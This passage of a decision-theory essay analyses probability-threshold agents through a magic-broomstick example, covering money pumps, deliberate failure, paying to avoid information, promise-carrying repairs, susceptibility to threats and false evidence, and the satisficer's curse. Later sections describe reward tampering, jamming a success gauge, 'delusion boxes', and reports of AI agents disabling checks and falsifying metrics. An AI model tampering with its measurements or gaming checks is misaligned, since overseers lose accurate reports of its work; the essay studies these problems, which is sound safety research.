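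Finally, the broomstick has to reason backwards. Without foresight it would see no reason to dig the ditch, because it already seems to have the flip between B and C without digging. If the result was B, it would then swap to A. The neighbour would get no ditch, but the expected impact would be 5, ten times what the broomstick had planned. Foresight is a fairly weak assumption here, because Gustafsson needs the agent to reason backwards only at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally. The argument therefore doesn't depend on what the agent would believe about itself after a mistake.

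### Failing on purpose

A required probability can also make an agent fail when it could easily have succeeded. Suppose the broomstick has one way to fill the cauldron, which always works and has an impact of 10. Doing nothing always fails and has no impact. If the broomstick can randomise, and acts with probability p, then

P(success) = p, and E[impact] = 10p.

The best permitted policy is for the broomstick to fill the cauldron with probability p = 0.95 and deliberately leave it empty otherwise, which reduces its expected impact from 10 to 9.5.

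The same thing happens whenever the lowest-impact acceptable option has a higher chance of success than the threshold requires. In the broomstick's original menu, filling once had a 0.96 chance of success and an impact of 2. With t = 0.95, a broomstick that can randomise does nothing about one time in 96, which lowers its chance of success to exactly 0.95. A designer who writes "at least 95%" probably hopes for more when more is easy to get, but the agent will provide exactly 95% if doing less always reduces impact.

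The multiplier also stops being a reliable guide here. In the example, the implied exchange rate is λ = 10, since each unit of success adds 10 units of impact. But a maximiser using this rate would score 10p − 10p = 0 for every p, so it would be indifferent between always acting, never acting and everything in between. With a higher rate it would always act, and with a lower one it never would, so no exchange rate makes it favour p = 0.95. Szepesvári explains why this is a general problem. Once we merge the rewards into one, some optimal policy never randomises, whereas the constrained problem may have no such solution.

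Szepesvári's example has two places, left and right, and only the next step counts. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. An agent on the right earns +1 on both. The expected second reward must not be negative. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, the best policy is to move from there with probability 1/4. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should move with probability 2/3. An agent on the left has the same options in both cases, but what it should do depends on how likely it was to start on the right, which again violates independence.

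Forbidding randomisation works in the cauldron example, because the broomstick then has to act. In general, however, Szepesvári shows that the best policy without randomisation can be far worse than the best one with it. Finding out whether any policy without randomisation satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since the broomstick could decide to do nothing whenever the seconds on a clock read 07, 27 or 47, which would work as well as a random number.

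Deliberate failure and the money pump require different things of the agent. To fail on purpose, the broomstick has to stick with doing nothing when the coin toss comes out that way. If it applies the threshold afresh a minute later, doing nothing is again unacceptable, so it tosses again. Without foresight, it would keep tossing until it acted, but a broomstick with foresight would wait until the last moment at which it could still fill the cauldron and toss then, because no earlier toss would be final.

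### What counts as one decision?

Suppose Mickey gives the broomstick ten tasks and it does each with a 95% chance of success. If the tasks are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The probability is 95% if they all depend on the same camera and fail together, and 50% if no two can fail together. In all three cases, the broomstick has met its requirement on every task.

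Charnes and colleagues call a separate requirement for each condition an individual chance constraint, and a requirement that all the conditions hold together a joint one. In *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, Miller and Wagner (1965) showed that, under certain restrictions, planners can turn a problem with a joint constraint into an ordinary optimisation problem with no random elements. For ten independent tasks to have a 95% chance of all succeeding, each needs a chance of about 99.5%. If every task starts with a 40% chance of failure and each check halves it, the broomstick needs 64 checks in total, compared with 30 if each task separately needs a 95% chance of success.

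Another natural reading is that 95% of tasks should succeed on average. Given twenty tasks, the broomstick could then do nineteen perfectly and never attempt the one with the most impact. This may be acceptable for a delivery company, but it is dangerous if the skipped task is a brake repair.

We can't determine from the mathematics which reading to use. If ten steps are all necessary to fill one cauldron, the joint version is clearly right, because completing only nine is no use to Mickey. But an agent that can decide what counts as a separate task has a reason to divide its work finely, since ten individual requirements are easier to meet than one joint requirement. The pile of pills raised a similar problem for ignoring improbable outcomes, which Barrington (2022) also discusses in *Deontological decision theory*. A required probability of success avoids that problem, because splitting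 an outcome into finer ones doesn't change the total probability of success, but it can still be easier or harder to meet depending on how the agent divides its decisions.

Moral philosophers have argued about the same difficulty. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith consider someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. On what they call the threshold view, the prohibition applies only if we are sufficiently certain that shooting would break it.

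Suppose, with invented numbers, that we may shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%. Two skiers threaten two different groups, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. We may shoot each skier, considered alone, but shooting both has a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, so we may not shoot both. Jackson and Smith conclude that the threshold view leads to implausible dilemmas, and Huemer builds on this argument in his case of the two artists.

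Aboodi and colleagues (2008) argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* that the dilemma disappears if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 4% risk of being shot while innocent, but neither can object to the risk to the other, so nobody can object to the combined 7.84%. Huemer's example shows that this reasoning can have terrible results when lives are at stake, since it permits a soldier to destroy a city as long as he picks it at random.

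The reply is more attractive for ordinary tasks, and it suggests when to treat decisions separately. If ten villagers each ask for a full cauldron, each can reasonably expect a 95% chance of getting one, but none of them asked for all ten to be full, so the broomstick can treat the requests separately. If one villager needs all ten, the required probability should apply to filling all of them.

This leaves the case of one person who makes many requests over time. Huemer points out that risks to one person still add up, so two acts can each be acceptable to that person while the pair is not. If Mickey gives the broomstick a thousand independent tasks and wants a 95% chance that none fails, each task needs a success probability of about 0.99995. No option in the broomstick's original menu is that reliable, so it would fall back on flooding the workshop every time.

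## Why might such an agent pay to avoid information, and can that be repaired?

A probability-threshold agent may dig a ditch to avoid learning something it could have ignored, for the same reason that it may dig one to avoid an offer it could have declined.

### Why information is normally worth having

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much an agent would give up to get it before acting. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses this measure to define the value of perfect information, which settles a question completely. For an expected utility maximiser, the value of information can't be negative if the information is free and the agent can ignore it.

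The proof is short. Let a* be the best action without the information. Whatever signal arrives, the agent can still choose a*, so the action it does choose is at least as good given that signal. Averaging over all the signals gives

E[max over a of E(u | a, signal)] ≥ E[E(u | a*, signal)] = E(u | a*).

Perfect information is also worth at least as much as any partial evidence, because an agent that knows the truth can always act as if it had received less precise evidence. Lecture slides from *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, present both as standard results.

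The capped lexicographic agent avoids this problem too. Improving any branch of its plan improves the whole plan, so learning which branch it is on can't make the plan worse. If anything, it seeks information too readily, because even a tiny gain in expected capped value outweighs the impact of getting the information.

### A planner that would rather not know

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found that both results can fail under a chance constraint. Blau applied ordinary decision analysis to the basic chance-constrained model and got

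0 > EVSI > EVPI,

where EVSI is the expected value of sample information (partial evidence, such as a test) and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. Such a planner would pay not to see the evidence, and would pay more not to learn the truth.

The broomstick can end up in the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cauldron has a 4% chance of leaking. If it is sound, pouring once fills it and has an impact of 2. If it leaks, only diverting the stream fills it, and that has an impact of 100. The broomstick must have at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, and it can't randomise. Tapping the cauldron reveals half of all leaks and never gives a false alarm, while looking underneath reveals every leak. The table compares a broomstick that reapplies its threshold after each discovery with one that only requires a 95% chance of success judged at the outset.

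| Check | P(success), threshold reapplied | E[impact], threshold reapplied | E[impact], judged at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 2 | 2 |
| Tap | 0.98 | 3.96 | 1.96 |
| Look | 1 | 5.92 | 1.92 |

Without a check, pouring once is good enough. But if the broomstick looks and sees a leak, pouring has no chance of working, so the reapplied threshold forces it to divert the stream. Tapping has a value of −1.96 in units of impact and looking has a value of −3.92, which is Blau's ordering. Both checks make success more likely, which Mickey might welcome, but the broomstick places no value on raising the probability of success above 95%.

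Suppose the neighbour is about to tell the broomstick whether the cauldron leaks. The broomstick will dig any ditch with an impact below 3.92 to keep him quiet. This is a dominated choice, because it could have listened, poured once whatever he said, and had the same chance of success without the ditch. It digs because it knows that if it heard about a leak, it would act on the news.

The broomstick in the last column looks, and gives up if it finds a leak. It still succeeds 96% of the time and avoids wasting 2 units of impact on a leaking cauldron. Tapping is worth 0.04 to this broomstick and looking is worth 0.08, so the usual ordering returns.

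Blau's planner is one case of a wider pattern. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) credits Wakker with showing that violations of independence can make an agent averse to information. The paper studies cautious agents that hold a set of probability estimates and rate each option by its lowest expected value. Free information can have negative value for these agents if they have to act on it, but not if they can choose a policy that ignores it. The threshold broomstick is physically able to ignore a leak, but doing so would break its own rule.

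The same paper mentions Schlee's result that perfect information has non-negative value under a weak dominance condition. The broomstick must violate that condition. If it knows there is a leak, it prefers diverting the stream to pouring, and if it knows there is no leak, it pours. Yet beforehand it ranks "pour whatever happens" above "divert the stream if there is a leak".

### The dispute over Blau's example

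Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They separated the dilemma into two parts, the negative values and the reversed order. They also complained that Blau had raised broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them in detail. Their complaint may be fair, but the inequality doesn't depend on those objections.

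Ten years later, Jagannathan (1985) gave a more constructive answer in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*. The planner knows the general form of a probability distribution but is missing one of its parameters, and can observe a random sample before deciding. Jagannathan first worked out the value of the sample for problems with recourse, in which the planner can correct a shortfall later at a cost, and then obtained similar results for chance-constrained problems using a utility function. In that version, the planner has no reason to pay to avoid information.

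LaValle (1987) objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming"* that adding a utility function creates a different problem. Good behaviour in the new problem therefore doesn't refute Blau's example, which is about the original problem.

The leaking cauldron example supports LaValle. An agent that maximises 1,000 × P(success) − E[impact] would, like the threshold broomstick, pour once if it knows nothing and divert the stream if it finds a leak. But it assigns looking a value of +36.08, because the extra 4% chance of success adds 40 and the extra impact subtracts 3.92. The two agents would do the same thing given the same knowledge, but the maximiser would pay to look while the threshold broomstick would pay to avoid looking.

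Jagannathan replied in the same issue of *Management Science*. According to Jagannathan's *Response* (1987), LaValle had claimed that the utility function must be linear in one of its arguments, but a simple counterexample shows that this claim rests on a misstated result. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Nau reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. So Jagannathan offered planners a well-behaved substitute for the constraint, but Blau's anomaly remains for anyone who wants the constraint itself.

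A parallel dispute concerned whether chance-constrained programming is a good way to model risky decisions. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson compared chance constraints with recourse models and judged chance-constrained programming seriously deficient. They argued that two problems can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent. Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that the simple example Hogan, Morris and Thompson used was wrong. The three answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this point was tangential.

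### Plans that the agent later abandons

The broomstick avoids information because it expects to abandon any plan to give up if there is a leak, just as it abandoned its plan to give up on frozen mornings. Control theorists call a series of decision problems time consistent if the plan that is best at the start remains best each time the agent re-solves the rest of the problem.

Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, show that ordinary problems of minimising expected cost are dynamically consistent, and that adding a probability constraint on the final result destroys this consistency. The inconsistency comes from imposing the same required probability at every restart, which they call a naive modelling choice.

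Constraints on long-run averages cause a similar problem. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that limits on how often an agent is expected to visit certain states and take certain actions there can make its only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle. This principle requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. The result concerns processes that can settle permanently into one of several separate groups of states.

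For example, suppose a coin toss sends the broomstick permanently to one of two villages, one dry and one wet, where it must fill a cauldron every day. It is allowed to fail on at most 5% of days in expectation. If water is hard to get in the dry village, the best policy may be to fail on 10% of days there and never in the wet village. But once the broomstick is in the dry village, a 10% failure rate exceeds the limit, so the rest of the plan looks unacceptable.

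Haviv found that constraints on each realised path avoid this problem. The broomstick would then have to keep failures to 5% of days in whichever village it reached, so it would have no reason to change its plan on arrival. However, it would have more impact in the dry village. This remedy also needs a long series of tasks. If there is only one cauldron, it ends up either full or not on each path, so requiring success on every path would mean requiring certain success, and the threshold would become strict priority again.

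### Carrying the promise forward

A single task needs a different repair. The 2010 paper restores consistency by letting decisions depend on the whole probability distribution over states as well as the actual state, but describing that distribution can take infinitely many numbers, so the calculation is usually impossible. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) shows that one extra number for each constraint is enough. For the broomstick, this number is the probability of success that the agent must still achieve, which we can call its promise.

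1. The broomstick starts with a promise of 0.95.
2. Before each chance event, it gives every possible result a promise of its own. These may differ, but their average, weighted by the probabilities of the results, must equal the current promise.
3. After the event, it keeps only the promise for the result that occurred, and minimises expected impact subject to that.
4. At the deadline, the promise must be no higher than 1 if the cauldron is full and no higher than 0 if it is empty.

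A branch can therefore fall below the threshold if others make up for it. Before looking for a leak, the broomstick can assign a promise of 0 to finding one and about 0.9896 to finding none, since 0.04 × 0 + 0.96 × 0.9896 is 0.95. If it then finds a leak, it does nothing, because a promise of 0 requires nothing of it.

To find the best way of dividing the promise, the agent works backwards from the deadline. Let J(x, z) be the least expected impact with which it can keep promise z from situation x. Then

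J(x, z) = min [impact of a + Σ pᵢ J(xᵢ, zᵢ)], over actions a and promises zᵢ with Σ pᵢ zᵢ = z,

where pᵢ is the probability of event i and xᵢ is the situation after it. At the deadline J is 0 if the agent has kept its promise and infinite if it hasn't. Carpentier and colleagues prove that this solves the original problem when the chance events are independent and have finitely many possible results. The remaining plan is then optimal for every combination of situation and promise.

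The test case for the method is a dam that can hold 20 units of water and starts with 10. In each of 12 periods, a random inflow of 0 to 4 units arrives and the operator can release up to 3 units to generate electricity. The operator wants as much revenue as possible while keeping a 90% chance of ending with at least 10 units.

Carpentier and colleagues first solved the problem with a fixed Lagrange multiplier, which sets a constant penalty for failure. In 10,000 simulated runs, the dam ended with enough water 90.3% of the time. In some dry runs, the decision rules stopped saving water for the target and released as much as possible, which ran the dam down. When the same rules were started after three periods with only 5 units of water, they succeeded 83.3% of the time. The rules that carried a promise forward succeeded 89.6% of the time in the full problem, almost exactly the target. When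 they were started after three periods with 5 units and a promise of 0.9, they succeeded 90.2% of the time but earned less revenue (87.71 instead of 92.04).

This test shows that the extended rules work for whatever promise the operator enters. It doesn't show that an agent would keep a reduced promise, because the researchers set the promise to 0.9 by hand at the restart. After a dry start, the original plan might have lowered the promise well below 0.9. The same rules would work for a broomstick that keeps its reduced promise and for one that resets it to 0.95 every morning, and the second would still pay to avoid information.

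### Passing targets forward in fixed proportions

The SatisfIA project's aspiration-based agents also pass targets forward, but by a simpler rule. The agent calculates the lowest and highest expected results it could achieve from each situation. When it reaches a new situation by chance, it sets its new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest for that situation.

For instance, an agent that wants 2.5 apples in expectation might take a bus that reaches the market in time with probability 2/3. It can buy three or six apples if the bus is on time and gets none if it is late, so taking the bus gives it between 2 and 4 apples in expectation. Its target is a quarter of the way up that range. If it reaches the market in time, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. Otherwise, its new target is 0. The average is still 2.5. SatisfIA's researchers prove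 that the agent achieves its original target in expectation whenever the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct. The target can also be a probability of success.

However, preserving the average isn't enough to stop an agent from paying to avoid information. Suppose the broomstick can randomise and uses this rule for its 95% target. It could achieve any probability of success from 0 to 1 with or without a leak, so its target stays at 0.95 in both cases. If it looks and finds a leak, it diverts the stream with probability 0.95, and its expected impact before looking is about 5.6. Without looking, it could meet the target with an impact of just under 2. A broomstick that wanted to minimise impact but had to use this rule would therefore still pay not to look. SatisfIA's agents choose among actions on other safety grounds, so this example doesn't predict their behaviour,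 but it shows why Carpentier and colleagues let the planner choose how to divide the promise.

### Is this only a way of sticking to a plan?

A broomstick that divides its promise in the best way and never resets it is safe from the Independence Money Pump. It expects to accept the rain barrel's 90% chance of success if the coin lands badly, so it has no reason to dig a ditch in the evening. More generally, it carries out the plan that was best at the start. Like the capped agent, it therefore can't end up with a worse version of what it could have kept by refusing every offer.

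This looks a lot like what decision theorists call resolute choice, which means following a plan even when you would act differently if you hadn't adopted it. The repaired broomstick also violates Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only what an agent can still reach should matter. Two broomsticks could stand beside identical leaking cauldrons, with the same knowledge and options, and still act differently. One has a promise of 0 left over from an earlier plan and does nothing, while the other has just been given a promise of 0.95 by Mickey and diverts the stream.

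Gustafsson rejects resolute choice in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and his objections depend on how the agent sticks to its plan. If it still prefers to divert the stream but doesn't, it acts against its preference at the moment of choice, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, he replies that a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything now. Calling this a second-order preference doesn't help, because an agent's overall preferences should already include everything it cares about. A milder rule, under which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate, would not keep the broomstick to its plan, because the broomstick does prefer to deviate.

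The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, or make itself unable to deviate. Gustafsson objects that this adds an option that wasn't in the original decision problem, and that an exploiter could present a version in which the extra option is too costly to use. He also argues that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because if an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, there was presumably something wrong with the old ones.

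Defenders of resolute choice reply that sticking to the plan serves the agent's own ends. Without a plan, the broomstick would have dug a ditch to avoid hearing about the leak, which is worse for it than following the plan. Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan, but denies that it is still a reason to follow it once the leak is visible. By then the agent's alternative is to divert the stream rather than dig a ditch, and it prefers diverting the stream to following the plan.

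A better reply is for the designer to build an agent that never has the conflicting preference. Mickey can define the primary objective from the start as a 95% chance of success, judged when he gives the order. A broomstick with that goal doesn't want to divert the stream when it sees the leak, so it needs no willpower and doesn't revise its preferences. Gustafsson's point about faulty preferences then counts against the broomstick that resets its threshold, but designers don't have to build that one.

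What remains is his objection to caring about branches that the agent can no longer reach. I find it unpersuasive for repeated tasks.

 

If Mickey gives the same order every morning, he gets a full cauldron on 96% of mornings and never has a diverted stream. The broomstick achieves this by giving up on leaky mornings. If he gives the order only once and that morning is leaky, he is left with an empty cauldron, even though it was likely to be filled when he gave the order. He may reasonably feel that the broomstick is just holding him to an earlier plan.

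The repair can also stop the broomstick from filling the cauldron after a low-impact way to do so appears. Suppose it has found the leak, its promise no longer requires it to fill the cauldron, and the neighbour unexpectedly offers to plug the hole for free. Filling the cauldron would then have an impact of only 2, but doing nothing has an impact of 0, so the broomstick leaves the cauldron empty. A broomstick that reset its threshold would have accepted the help and filled it.

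### Changing itself before it looks

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the limited satisficer, has remarked that an agent has no reason to avoid information if it can modify itself first. He was discussing a doubly bounded satisficer, which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. Without self-modification, such an agent has even more reason to avoid information than one with only a lower limit. If the broomstick wanted its chance of success to stay between 0.95 and 0.97, pouring once would be acceptable before it looked. After it looked, its chance of success from pouring would be either 0 or 1, both outside the limits. But if it first turned itself into a machine that pours once whatever it sees, it could look safely.

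The threshold broomstick can do the same. Before looking, it prefers the plan that a promise-keeping broomstick would follow, so by its own standards it should become one.

Gustafsson's point about costs still applies. Suppose the modification adds k units of impact, and the neighbour again threatens to reveal whether the cauldron leaks. If the broomstick modifies itself, listens and gives up if there is a leak, its expected impact is 1.92 + k. If it digs a ditch of size d to keep the neighbour quiet, its impact is 2 + d, so it digs only if d is less than k − 0.08. With k = 0.5, the largest ditch the neighbour can get shrinks from almost 3.92 units to almost 0.42. If the designer builds in the promise from the start, k is zero and the neighbour gets nothing.

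But the change has to be made before the broomstick gets the information. If Mickey switches the broomstick on beside a cauldron that it can already see leaking, there is no other possible case to make up for this one, and the broomstick has to divert the stream to meet its threshold of 0.95.

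## What happens at the threshold when the estimate of success is wrong or manipulated?

A probability-threshold agent has to estimate its chance of success, and it behaves very differently when the estimate is just above the required probability than when it is just below.

### A small change in the estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.95 and the broomstick can't randomise. Pouring once has an impact of 1 and an estimated 0.951 chance of filling the cauldron. Diverting the stream has an impact of 10 and a 0.99 chance. The broomstick pours. If its estimate for pouring falls to 0.949, it diverts the stream instead, so a change of 0.002 in one estimate makes its impact ten times as large.

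Any agent with only a few plans to choose from has to switch between them at some point as its estimates change, so the switch alone isn't the problem. A broomstick could instead give a plan no points for a chance of success of 0.94 or less, 18 points for 0.96 or more, and a proportional number in between, then subtract the plan's impact. Its score would rise steeply but continuously with the chance of success.

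| Estimate for pouring | Score for pouring | Score for the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.951 | 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 | 18 − 10 = 8 |
| 0.949 | 8.1 − 1 = 7.1 | 18 − 10 = 8 |

This gradual broomstick also switches to the stream, but its best score falls only from 8.9 to 8. It switches at 0.95, where it is indifferent between the two plans, so a small error there hardly matters to it. The threshold broomstick is never close to indifferent. It rates pouring as 9 units better than the stream just above 0.95, and as unacceptable just below.

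Some animals seem to have a similar switch. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites foraging studies in which animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to get less food than they need, and reliable ones when they expect to get enough.

The size of the jump in impact depends on which other plans are available. If the broomstick could make up a shortfall of 0.001 with a little extra checking, its impact would rise only slightly. The jump is large when the next plan that meets the threshold is much more disruptive. It is largest when no plan meets the threshold, because the broomstick then maximises its chance of success whatever the impact.

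### Threats and sabotage

The neighbour can use the jump without lying. He threatens to damage the bucket unless the broomstick digs him a ditch. The damage would lower the chance of success from 0.951 to 0.949. The broomstick will dig any ditch with an impact below 9, because pouring and digging together have less impact than diverting the stream. The gradual broomstick would refuse any ditch with an impact above 0.9, and a maximiser that values certain success at 30 units of impact would refuse any above 0.06.

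If the stream has dried up and no other plan reaches 0.95, the threshold broomstick will dig a ditch of any size the neighbour demands, because refusing would leave it with no acceptable plan. This resembles limit exploitation, but it works only when the plan's chance of success is near the threshold. If pouring had a 0.97 chance of success, the neighbour would have to be able to lower that chance by more than 0.02.

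The broomstick doesn't make a dominated choice by giving in to the neighbour's threat. If he will carry it out, the broomstick can no longer keep the bucket undamaged without giving in, so it picks the best of the remaining options. Maximisers give in to threats too, but the threshold broomstick is unusual in how much it will sacrifice to prevent trivial damage. If the neighbour charges for access to the stream, he can also profit by damaging the bucket without threatening anyone.

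### False evidence and selective evidence

The neighbour could also leave the bucket alone and make the broomstick doubt that pouring will work. Weak evidence is enough. If the broomstick thinks it is 1.05 times as likely to hear a certain rumour when pouring will fail as when pouring will work, hearing that rumour lowers its estimate from 0.951 to below 0.95.

A deceived broomstick loses by its own standards, because it causes 9 extra units of impact when pouring would have met its requirement. But it made the right choice given what it believed, so the loss doesn't show a flaw in its preferences. Mickey might worry more about deception that makes an inadequate option look good enough. If the neighbour is selling a bad bucket and makes its 0.90 chance of filling the cauldron look like 0.951, the broomstick buys it, and the cauldron stays empty twice as often as Mickey allowed.

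An agent that understands a manipulator's motives can protect itself to some extent. If the manipulator would make the same claim whether or not it was true, hearing the claim is no evidence that it is true.

Honest evidence can have the same effect, however, if the neighbour chooses which evidence to produce. Suppose he offers a genuine test of the bucket. If pouring is going to fail, the bucket never gets a certificate, and if pouring is going to work, it gets one about 4% of the time. A certificate raises the estimate to 1, and the lack of one lowers it to 0.949, which is below the threshold. These must average out to the original estimate of 0.951, but about 96% of the time there is no certificate and the broomstick diverts the stream. Its expected impact rises from 1 to about 9.6. A broomstick that carries its promise forward, the repair for giving something up to avoid information,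 would keep pouring after the test, but that repair doesn't help against lies.

### When does it pay to fool yourself?

Suppose a gauge on the cauldron shows the water level, and the broomstick can jam it so that it reads "full".

| Plan | P(cauldron full) | P(gauge reads full) | E[impact] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jam the gauge | 0 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Pour once | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2 |

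If success means a full cauldron, jamming the gauge doesn't help, so the broomstick pours water. If success means that the gauge reads "full" at 1pm, jamming it achieves that with less impact than pouring. In the second case, the broomstick does very well by its own standards, and only Mickey loses out, because his cauldron isn't filled.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that learn to maximise a reward signal. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They conclude that a standard reward-maximising agent may have a reason to tamper with the information used to calculate its reward.

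A cap on the goal doesn't remove that reason. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that can reach its goal at most once, for a utility of 1, and judges whether it has done so from its observations alone. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. The agent may have access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it choose its own observations. If faking success takes m steps and really reaching the goal takes n, they argue that the agent will use the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 2^(m−n). If faking success takes three steps and reaching the goal takes ten, any probability above 1/128 is enough.

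Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, and then calculate utility from the model. He can't see his dogs, for example, but believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they really are, so he wouldn't want to be deceived about them. An agent built this way wouldn't jam the gauge, because it predicts that doing so would leave the cauldron empty. For the same reason, it wouldn't write "0.99" into its own memory, provided it judges this plan by its present estimate and not the one it would have afterwards.

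Everitt and colleagues support this solution but point out two requirements. The part of the agent that assigns rewards has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may learn to enter belief states that this part misinterprets. The beliefs also have to keep track of the task. A model that learns only to predict future observations need not represent the water level if no possible observation would reveal it.

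An agent that reapplies its threshold after every discovery is an exception. Such a broomstick has a reason to freeze its estimate at 0.951 before the neighbour runs his test, even if it cares about the real cauldron, just as it had a reason to modify itself before looking for a leak. Carrying the promise forward removes both reasons.

### Is tampering the least disruptive way to succeed?

When an agent's success is judged by a measurement, the low-impact criterion makes tampering with that measurement more attractive. *Defining AI wireheading*, a post on an online forum, explains why. It defines wireheading as manipulating a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal that the channel is meant to measure, and the channel has to be "much smaller" than the thing it measures. In its example, an AI has to increase air pressure. Building small domes around the world's barometers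 and pumping in extra air is wireheading, but filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide isn't, because it changes the world on the same scale as the intended goal. The domes have far less impact than any method that really raises atmospheric pressure, so an agent that looks for the least disruptive way to get a high reading is looking for something very close to wireheading.

The threshold can make the broomstick more likely to jam the gauge, but it also limits how far the broomstick will go to keep it jammed. If an agent could either pour, with a 0.99 chance of a "full" reading, or jam the gauge, with a 0.951 chance, one that cared only about the reading would pour, while the threshold broomstick would jam the gauge. But a maximiser that had jammed the gauge might then barricade the workshop to stop anyone repairing the gauge. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward maximiser with a delusion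 box can end up behaving like an agent whose only task is to survive. The threshold broomstick guards its jammed gauge only as much as it must to reach 0.95.

Making success depend on the cauldron itself is a more direct remedy than relying on the impact measure. A good impact measure might count the harm that follows when Mickey relies on a false reading, but that harm may come long after 1pm, and someone must have thought to include it.

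Agents already tamper in this way. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on ten categories of task, finds that current agents often cheat. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites cases in which agents disabled checks in their code or falsified intermediate metrics, and warns that agents that improve themselves can pass such changes on to later versions. This evidence shows that agents find these shortcuts when they exist, but not that a low-impact criterion causes tampering.

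Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* instead proposes giving an AI a wish to score well that its developers can easily satisfy. The AI would then have less reason to get its score in more dangerous ways. This would be like letting the broomstick set the gauge to "full" whenever it asked, while Mickey judged the water level by some other means.

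### Sixteen plans that look good enough

An estimate can also be wrong without any tampering. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, warn that an agent may prefer a state in which a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward although the true reward is small. The more options an agent considers, the more likely one of them is to look good by mistake.

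Suppose the broomstick considers 100 plans, each with a true success probability of 0.93, so none meets the threshold of 0.95. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is about the accuracy it would get from 160 trial runs of each plan. A plan appears to qualify if its estimate is too high by at least one standard deviation. This will happen for about 16 of the plans, and the broomstick takes the one with the least impact. If impact is unrelated to the errors, the estimate for that plan will be about 0.96 on average, although its true success probability is 0.93.

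Marks (2013) names this effect in *The Satisficer's Curse*. An agent systematically overvalues any uncertain prospect that it chooses because an estimate exceeds a threshold. Marks presents this as a more general version of the optimiser's curse, which affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces that term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their example of options that are all equally good. With three options, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten, by 1.54.

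With 100 plans, a maximiser's highest estimate would be too high by about 0.05, or 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the threshold broomstick. But when plans differ in quality, a high estimate is some evidence of a good plan, so choosing the highest estimate favours good plans. Among plans whose estimates reach 0.95, the threshold broomstick ignores differences in the estimates and chooses the one with the least impact.

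Errors in the estimate of success can be dangerous when careless plans are also less disruptive. Suppose 90 of 100 plans are careless and have a true success probability of 0.93, which is below the threshold. The other ten have a probability of 0.97, which is above it, but they take more work and have more impact. With errors in the estimates, about 14 careless plans and eight good ones appear to qualify. The agent then almost always picks a careless one, because it chooses the plan with the least impact among those that appear to qualify.

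*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) describes the same problem in planning under a budget. A planner who considers only strategies whose estimated cost is within the budget tends to select those whose cost has been underestimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

In principle, an ideal Bayesian agent avoids the problem. It would know that most plans have a success probability near 0.93, and would treat an estimate of 0.96 as partly luck. If true probabilities varied around 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the agent would lower that estimate to 0.936 and reject the plan. Ben-Haim notes Smith and Winkler's proof that this method removes the optimiser's curse, but asks where the agent would get the distributions it needs.

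### Safety margins

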